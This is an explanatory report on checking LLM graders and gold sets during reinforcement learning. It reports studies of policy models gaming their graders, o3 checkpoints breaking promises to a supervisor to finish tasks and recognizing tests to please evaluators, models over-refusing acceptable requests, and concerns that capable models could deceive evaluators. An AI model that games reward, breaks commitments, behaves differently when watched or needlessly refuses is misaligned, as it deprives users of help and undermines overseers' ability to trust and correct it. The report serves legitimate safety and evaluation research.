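A grader's false alarms become harder to detect during training. The policy model learns to avoid acceptable outputs that the grader penalizes, so these outputs become rare in later samples, and the grader's measured specificity may even improve. The harm is that the model stops giving acceptable answers, so a developer should also check for over-refusal.

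### Why errors among the highest scores matter most

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem for reward models in 2022. They used a stronger model in place of human judges, which let them estimate true quality throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as a rise in true quality, then a peak and a decline as optimization continues, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

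In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, grading errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most harm. The analysis assumes that the grader's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training, and that training weights each output by e^(score / β). At a β of 0.1, outputs from the top tenth of scores would make up about 63% of what the trained model produces, and outputs from the bottom half less than 1%. A grader that ranks the top tenth correctly can therefore still train a good model even if it misjudges many of the rest. If a grader ranks the top outputs in reverse order, the model may look acceptable after a little training but gets much worse with more.

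Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics written by GPT-4.1 against the same model's overall preferences. On 1,000 prompts, the first version of the rubrics matched those preferences in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure could fall below 50% because ties counted as errors. After GPT-4.1 revised the rubrics by comparing four pairs of excellent answers, the figures rose to 68.9% and 49.2%.

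The revisions also delayed overoptimization. In long training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Models trained with rubrics revised using several varied pairs of excellent answers declined only late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so human judges might not have seen the same improvement.

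A grader's overall accuracy on a gold set can be misleading, even when the outputs are fresh. A grader that is 90% accurate may make most of its mistakes on poor outputs, where they do little harm, or on the outputs that training will reinforce. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for the highest-scoring outputs.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case when one of their training runs collapsed. Their grader decided whether each answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. The policy model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and introduced a solution without giving one, but the grader kept marking them correct.

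The researchers then gave ten responses with no useful content to a range of graders, using questions from five benchmarks. They also measured how well each grader agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers.

| Grader | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B, used in the collapsed run** | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
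| **GPT-4o** | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to reject empty responses** | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Graders' agreement with people on ordinary answers didn't reliably predict this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more than Qwen2.5-7B did but accepted empty responses about five times as often. Asking the graders to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help, because it lowered the larger model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

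Zhao and colleagues trained the last grader in the table on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 answers that were cut off after the first sentence and labeled incorrect. The added examples didn't include the ten test responses, so the improvement carried over to some new cases. A policy model trained against this grader could still find other kinds of mistakes.

A developer can easily test for this weakness by adding empty, truncated and irrelevant answers to the gold set, because labeling them takes no expertise. If a grader accepts 14.6% of such answers and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 96% chance that it will accept at least one of 20. But this only tests for failures that someone has thought of.

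### Scores that rise while quality falls

Most exploits are less obvious than an empty answer, and finding them requires judging outputs throughout training. Human judging is expensive, so the main recent experiments use stronger models in place of people.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they used both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the model's answers to 1,000 prompts from a difficult part of HealthBench. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

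A gap between the two scores doesn't prove reward hacking, because the second grader may just be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at whether each score rose or fell. If Claude were always 20 points too strict, its scores would still rise when the answers improved, so a fixed bias can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. But Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed, and only human labels could rule that out.

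Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether a model deserved the new points it earned during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they collected the model's answers to 300 prompts and identified the criteria that its grader newly marked as satisfied. Three leading models from different companies then judged the same criteria. The researchers counted a new point as undeserved only if all three models rejected it.

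| Share of new credits that were wrong | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical questions** | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| **Science questions** | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the three models on 82.9% of the medical criteria. A developer who relied on that figure would not have expected almost two-thirds of the later credits to be wrong. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. These mistakes are worth including in a gold set because their proportions barely changed during training.

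A more accurate grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. The three models compared answers from the strong grader's medical run with the original model's. They rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but rated the original's better on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

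A gold set labeled with the same rubric can't show what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar problem by using separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training. A small model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an AI model, applied both sets of criteria, so the result still depends on its judgment.

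### Models that learn what the grader wants

A policy model can exploit a grader's mistakes without any idea that a grader exists. But a capable model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the grader or its developers by changing its beliefs about both. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders want honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should favor finishing the task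 over honesty more than the second does. If it follows its developers, the second copy should do so more.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

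| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Believed the grader rewards finishing the task** | 40% | 87% |
| **Believed the grader rewards honesty** | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preference more often on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described users and company leaders disagreeing, the results changed comparatively little during training, so a growing tendency to believe the documents doesn't fully explain the trend. The increase was smaller and less certain in some evaluations, and the experiment covered only one training run.

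If a model is seeking reward, labels on its training outputs may not show how it behaves elsewhere. If it is honest because it believes the grader checks for honesty, people will correctly label its outputs as honest, and the grader will give them the same label. The model might behave differently where it sees no sign of a grader. Labeling some outputs from ordinary use would help, but Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognized a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

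### Refreshing the gold set during training

According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard remedy for overoptimization of a reward model is to periodically collect new human feedback and retrain the reward model on it, which is slow and expensive. A developer using a prompted grader needs fewer labels, because the labels are only needed to find the grader's new mistakes.

The new labels should cover outputs from the current policy model, sampled at several points in training, because nobody can predict when an exploit will appear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders known biases, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise. The policy model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to do so sooner when the favored feature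 already appeared more often in good answers. In five of those six runs, the exploit spread rapidly over the next 100 steps.

By the rule of three, labeling 60 randomly chosen outputs is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one example of an exploit that affects 5% of outputs. Labelers still have to recognize the exploit, which is difficult if each answer looks reasonable on its own. Wang and colleagues found that two automatic monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six exploited runs. An AI agent that compared early and late outputs and examined the high-scoring ones found all six. Labelers should also see early and late answers to the same prompts side by side.

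About half of the new labels should go to the highest-scoring outputs, where mistakes do the most harm. The other half should go to a random sample, because labels on top-scoring outputs can't be used to measure false alarms or the grader's overall error rate. Late in training, too many outputs may get top scores for the grader to single out the best ones. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. When ties are this common, the developer can draw at random from the tied outputs or use a stricter grader to separate them.

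A second grader can check the training grader between human checks. Mahmoud and colleagues ran one on 300 prompts every 25 steps, and Yang and colleagues ran one on up to 1,000 prompts every 20 steps. Neither schedule requires new human labels. Yang and colleagues' second grader cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for every reward. The second grader should come from a different model family than the training grader, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a related grader understated the decline in quality.

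Two graders can still share a mistake, and a second grader can be wrong where the first is right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two unrelated models compare a trained model's science answers with the original model's. One preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. People have to settle disagreements like this, and reviewing a sample of the disputed outputs is a good use of their time.

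The clearest warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while human ratings stay flat or fall. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends inspecting the trained model's behavior on representative prompts and comparing its final outputs with earlier ones, but doesn't say how many to read. People could compare answers from two checkpoints without knowing which is which. If they truly preferred the later one 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. With only 30, the ratings could look flat even if the model had improved or worsened.

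Developers should also not choose the final model by the grader's score alone. OpenAI's product keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward from the customer's grader on a validation set. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training grader's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint. With the weak grader, the three reference models' scores had peaked much earlier, so selecting by reward would have kept the versions that exploited the grader most.

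For a run of 600 steps, the developer in the running example might plan the following human checks, with a second grader scoring 300 outputs every 25 steps:

| When | What people judge | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps 100, 300 and 600** | 60 of the highest-scoring outputs and 60 random ones each time | 360 |
| **When the two graders' scores diverge** | 60 outputs on which they disagree | 60 |
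| **Before choosing the final model** | 200 blind comparisons between two checkpoints | 200 |

This is 620 judgments, more than the 500 labels in the original gold set. An exploit that starts just after step 300 could still spread widely before people next check, unless the second grader detects it.

Changing the grader alone, unlike changing the specification, doesn't require relabeling, so the developer can run the new version on all the stored outputs. *OPD Before RL* revised its grader's prompt to require quotes of supporting text and forbid credit for an answer's own claims of correctness. Regrading the stored answers with this prompt lowered their scores, which showed that some of the earlier credit was undeserved.

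The developer can add newly discovered exploits to the tuning examples, but the next test needs fresh held-out outputs, which should come from a policy model trained against the revised grader. Stored outputs reflect only what earlier models learned to exploit, and the revised grader may have different weaknesses.

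## How much oversight a few hundred judgments provide

When developers replace human ratings with a grader and a small gold set, people still make some of the decisions but not all of them. OpenAI's rule-based rewards are the best available test of this replacement, because Mu and colleagues compared models trained with them to models trained on human safety ratings.

### How the trained models behaved

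The research team's blind evaluation included the two large models already compared and a third model trained without safety data. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Human evaluation (%) | No safety data | Human safety ratings | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses without disallowed content** | 93.6 ± 1.3 | 100 | 97.3 ± 0.9 |
| **Acceptable requests not refused** | 98.1 ± 0.8 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 97.0 ± 1.0 |
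| **F1 score, combining the two rows above** | 95.8 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 1.3 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |

Rule-based rewards scored 5.4 points higher than human ratings. That difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their 1.3-point advantage over the model with no safety data is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The F1 score weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so the model with no safety data ranks above one that produced no disallowed content. A developer who thought one unsafe answer was worse than several needless refusals might prefer the model trained on human ratings.

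There is also less evidence on safety than the table suggests, because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. The published percentages fit 9 unsafe responses out of 330 with rule-based rewards and 21 out of 330 with no safety data, so the top row seems to include answers to acceptable requests. If all the unsafe responses came from the 70 prompts, the two models failed on about 13% and 30% of them. By the rule of three, even a model with a perfect score on those 70 prompts could still fail on about 4% of such prompts in general.

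Public test prompts gave similar results on over-refusal. On 198 harmless requests from XSTest, GPT-4 judged that the model trained with rule-based rewards answered 99.5%, compared with 95.5% for the model trained on human ratings. The three models scored about the same on four tests of general ability.

### The comparison at 518 completions

When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 completions, the medium-sized model's F1 score was 81.5, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards. Nearly all of the gap came from over-refusal. The model with reduced human data avoided disallowed content in 94.9% of its responses, compared with 94.5% for rule-based rewards, but it answered only 71.5% of acceptable requests, compared with 93.7%. These percentages are again corrected for the apparently swapped column headings.

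The researchers suspect that so few ratings couldn't teach a reward model where to draw the line on refusals.

The researchers call the comparison inexact because the labelers differed, but the labels also contained different amounts of information. Each completion in the human dataset received one rating from 1 to 7. For the gold set, the researchers marked each relevant proposition true or false, making 13 to 18 judgments per completion and about 7,600 in total.

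The training data also differed. Before reinforcement learning, the model in the rule-based run learned to imitate thousands of synthetic ideal answers, while the other model had only the ideal answers from its small human dataset. Two further experiments show how much this could matter. The F1 score was 92.2 with rule-based rewards but no synthetic answers, and 92.3 with synthetic answers but no rule-based rewards, although none of the hard refusals in the second experiment were in the ideal style.

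Either ingredient was therefore enough to beat the 81.5 from human ratings. The gold set contributed to both, because the researchers used the tuned grader to reject synthetic answers that lacked the intended traits. The comparison shows that 518 labels can be very useful when they support an automated system that produces and scores thousands of examples, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels themselves.

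### How the larger human dataset failed

The full human dataset contained roughly 27,000 ratings, assuming raters scored four completions for each of about 6,700 safety prompts. Although the raters knew the policy and had spent several months labeling similar prompts, the first model trained on their ratings refused every acceptable request.

The problem was the mix of examples. The instructions asked raters to collect diverse completions but didn't say how often acceptable requests should be paired with refusals, which raters would mark as bad. Refusals marked as good outnumbered refusals marked as bad by three to one. Every individual rating could have been correct, so checking them one at a time might not have revealed the problem. The F1 score of 91.7 comes from a model trained after the researchers had added refusals to the data.

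This failure is the best argument for a small gold set. People rated about 50 times as many completions and still had less control over the result. With rule-based rewards, the grader penalizes needless refusals whenever the policy model produces them, so nobody has to collect enough examples of bad refusals beforehand.

A small set is also easier to inspect. At two minutes per completion, one person could read all 518 in about 17 hours, while reading 27,000 would take about 900 hours. The people who wrote the policy can label a small set themselves and discuss each difficult case.

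However, better instructions could have prevented the human dataset's failure, and rule-based rewards have a similar weakness. Mu and colleagues' default training produced poor soft refusals, which they improved by including more self-harm prompts in training. Measuring the grader's accuracy on the gold set couldn't have revealed this problem, because the problem came from the mix of training prompts.

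### Which decisions people keep

Much of the apparent loss of human control had already happened under the older method, in which a reward model scores outputs during reinforcement learning.

| Decision | Training on human ratings | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **What the policy should say** | Researchers and other stakeholders | Researchers and other stakeholders |
| **How to rank flawed answers** | Raters, following instructions | Researchers, through ranking rules |
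| **Whether an example breaks a rule** | Raters, for about 27,000 completions | Researchers for 518 completions, the grader for the rest |
| **How to score each output during reinforcement learning** | Reward model | Grader and reward model |
| **Whether the trained model is good enough** | Researchers | Researchers |

The main change is who decides whether an example breaks a rule, which is the reason for the warning about reduced human oversight and amplified bias. Mu and colleagues advise developers to check the grader's accuracy, measure its biases and consider using human data as well. A gold set like theirs can measure accuracy, but measuring bias requires a different design. For example, a developer could label pairs of conversations identical except for the user's dialect, then check whether the grader treats them differently.

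Keeping the human data doesn't seem to hurt performance. When Mu and colleagues added rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on human safety ratings, the medium-sized model's F1 score rose from 85.7 to 93.9, almost the same as the 94.1 it scored with rule-based rewards and no human safety ratings. The F1 score doesn't measure whether the human data reduced bias.

Lilian Weng, a co-author of the research, disputes that human raters offer much more independent judgment than a model. She argues in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that vague instructions produce poor data, so developers narrow them until raters have the same rules a model would receive. The example of raters who favored a US suicide hotline number supports this view.

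But people who apply a rule to many cases may notice that it gives bad results. The practitioners in the EvalGen study changed their criteria while labeling because they saw things in the outputs that they hadn't considered. A grader that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't report a problem with a rule. Labeling a gold set gives people some chance to find bad rules, but Mu and colleagues generated their 518 completions to display traits already in the policy, so surprises were less likely than with real conversations.

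### Correct labels under a bad rule

Mu and colleagues assume that stakeholders have already agreed on a policy and treat its design as outside their work. Their gold labels can test whether the grader correctly identifies the behavior the policy describes, but not whether the policy is right.

For example, under their policy, the ideal reply to a user who asks about suicide encourages them to seek help but doesn't provide specific resources. The researchers rated one reply "less good" because it gave the number of a US lifeline. A clinician might prefer a reply that gave the right number for the user's country. The labelers could correctly mark "provides resources" as true, and the grader could agree with them every time, without anyone considering the clinician's objection.

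Astral Codex Ten considers the content of the rules the more important question as models get better at following them. The article compares several options for whose instructions should take priority when AI systems act with more autonomy, including the developer, the government and the written specification. It also describes a proposal by Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's alignment team, in which ordinary people would debate difficult questions with help from experts and vote on the answers. An AI would learn to simulate such debates. A small number of human judgments would again guide many AI decisions, but people would be judging what the AI ought to do. The article's objection is that this could tie future decisions to the opinions of a few people at one moment.

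Defenders of written rules can reply that outsiders can at least read and criticize them, while nobody can easily infer a policy from 27,000 ratings. That advantage depends on the developer publishing the rules and on someone having the power to change them.

### Mistakes that the checks can miss

Mu and colleagues reused their grader prompts in the automatic evaluation, so a kind of condescension that the grader missed could spread during training and still count as good style. The most convincing answer to this objection is their human evaluation, which covered 353 prompts and three models, or about 1,059 responses, roughly twice as many as the gold set contains.

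That answers the objection for disallowed content and over-refusal, but the published human results don't include refusal style. The finding that 76.7% of the medium-sized model's hard refusals had the ideal style therefore depends on the grader alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects more broadly in *On Deliberative Alignment* that human checks after training catch only the misbehavior people can identify, which he expects to be roughly what other methods already catch. A capable model might deceive its evaluators, or follow the written rules while pursuing something its developers wouldn't want. He accepts that deliberative alignment works well for everyday safety, such as resisting jailbreaks, but would be alarmed if developers relied on it as their main way of aligning more capable systems.

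Some of this criticism applies less to rule-based rewards. Mowshowitz worries about a model judging its own outputs during training, whereas Mu and colleagues used a separate, fixed grader. But the point about human checks applies to any gold set. If a deceptive answer looks honest to the labelers, they will mark it honest, and collecting 50,000 labels from the same people wouldn't help.

Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic about AI judging AI, and compares it to the occultist Aleister Crowley's attempt to stop saying the word "I". Crowley cut himself with a razor after each slip, which worked because he could always tell when he had said the word. The comparison works for a proposition such as "the response contains an apology", because the evidence is in the text. It is less convincing for a rule against deceiving the user, because a grader may need to know what the model knew or intended.

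Human raters have the same limitation, so the objection is a reason to add other kinds of evidence rather than to prefer large human datasets. One example is the experiments that changed o3's beliefs about what its grader would reward.

### The ratio of labels to graded outputs

Mu and colleagues' grader scored about 27,000 synthetic completions and at least 5,900 outputs during reinforcement learning, which is more than 60 graded outputs for each completion in the gold set. Counting propositions separately barely changes the ratio, because the grader also answered 13 to 18 questions about each output. For Constitutional AI, the ratio was more than 400 to 1.

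These ratios show that people read only a small fraction of the material, and the fraction shrinks as training grows. They reveal very little about how precisely people measured the grader's accuracy. If a grader has an error rate of 6.4%, a random sample of 500 outputs will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true rate. The margin is practically the same whether the grader scores 33,000 outputs or 33 million. For the same reason, a national opinion poll doesn't need many more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

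The calculation works only if the labeled outputs are a random sample of those the grader will score. The 518 completions were synthetic, and the researchers also used them to tune the prompts. Labeling twice as many of the same kind would have improved the ratio without fixing either problem. A few hundred fresh labels on the policy model's own outputs would have been a better measure of the grader's accuracy in training.

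A low ratio does matter for rare or new behavior, since people can't judge a kind of output they have never seen. Errors also become more numerous with scale. A grader that wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 outputs will approve about 33 bad outputs among 33,000 and about 33,000 among 33 million. A developer who expands training a thousandfold may therefore need a lower error rate, and more labels to demonstrate it, even though the old estimate is still as precise as it was.

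The ratio also gives every judgment equal weight, although one label may expose a badly worded rule while another only confirms an obvious threat. Developers would learn more from a record of what they changed because of the labels than from the total number of labels.

### Disclosing how people checked the grader

Outsiders can judge a gold set only if the developer reports how it was used. Mu and colleagues published their labels and prompts, so anyone can relabel the examples or question the rules. But OpenAI's later report on sensitive conversations gave no accuracy figure for its graders.

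*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One criterion requires a report to state whether the developer compared an automated grader with human experts, with another grader, or with neither. If experts took part, the report should give their number and qualifications. For full credit, the report must also give a measure of agreement and state whether the comparison covered all the responses or only some. In the standard's invented example, three microbiologists grade a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 responses.

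A developer that did no validation can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why. The standard is meant to assess reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a high score doesn't mean that the grader is accurate.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. These totals cover many aspects of testing besides grader validation, and all three reports predate the standard.

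Government institutes have since made similar recommendations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It advises evaluators to compare AI graders with human judgments on a representative sample, keep tuning data separate from the data behind their final results, and save the grader's logs. It sets no minimum number of labels or level of agreement, and it excludes refusal testing, where many safety graders are used. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls on evaluators to disclose how far people audited automated scores. Its example is a grader that miscounts refusals and so skews the results in one direction.

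A few paragraphs and tables can be enough to disclose a grader check well, as in *RealityTest* (2026), which examines whether AI systems admit to being AI. Two people independently labeled 305 responses from five models and disagreed on 6.2% of them. Kappa was 0.906 between the two people and 0.895 between the grader and the human labels. The researchers also reported scores for each type of answer and each model, because their grader and one of the tested models both came from Anthropic. Because they had sampled the three types of answer equally, they recalculated the overall score for the mix the models actually produced.

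*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) surveyed 24 papers and found that they rarely stated choices such as how they handled ties and invalid outputs. It also points out that five common measures of correlation nearly always give the same number for yes-or-no labels, so reporting all five usually adds nothing to reporting one.

High consistency can be misleading too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that two graders in production use were highly consistent but severely biased by the position of the answers they compared. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines a problem with the human labels. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one gold label, even when the criteria allow more than one reasonable answer. A developer should therefore report how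 often the labelers' individual ratings differed.

All of these proposals concern evaluations, so a developer could follow them and still disclose nothing about a grader it used only in training. Outsiders would need to know who labeled the gold set for such a grader, how they chose the outputs, which labels they held out, and how many violations of each rule the set contained. Outsiders would also need to know which version of the policy model produced the outputs, and whether the developer used the same grader to evaluate the finished model.

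If all the labels are published, later models may train on them. ISED recommends withholding part of a test set for this reason and suggests that independent organizations could hold it. For a gold set, an outside group could label a few hundred recent training outputs using the developer's written policy, then publish the grader's error counts without releasing the outputs.
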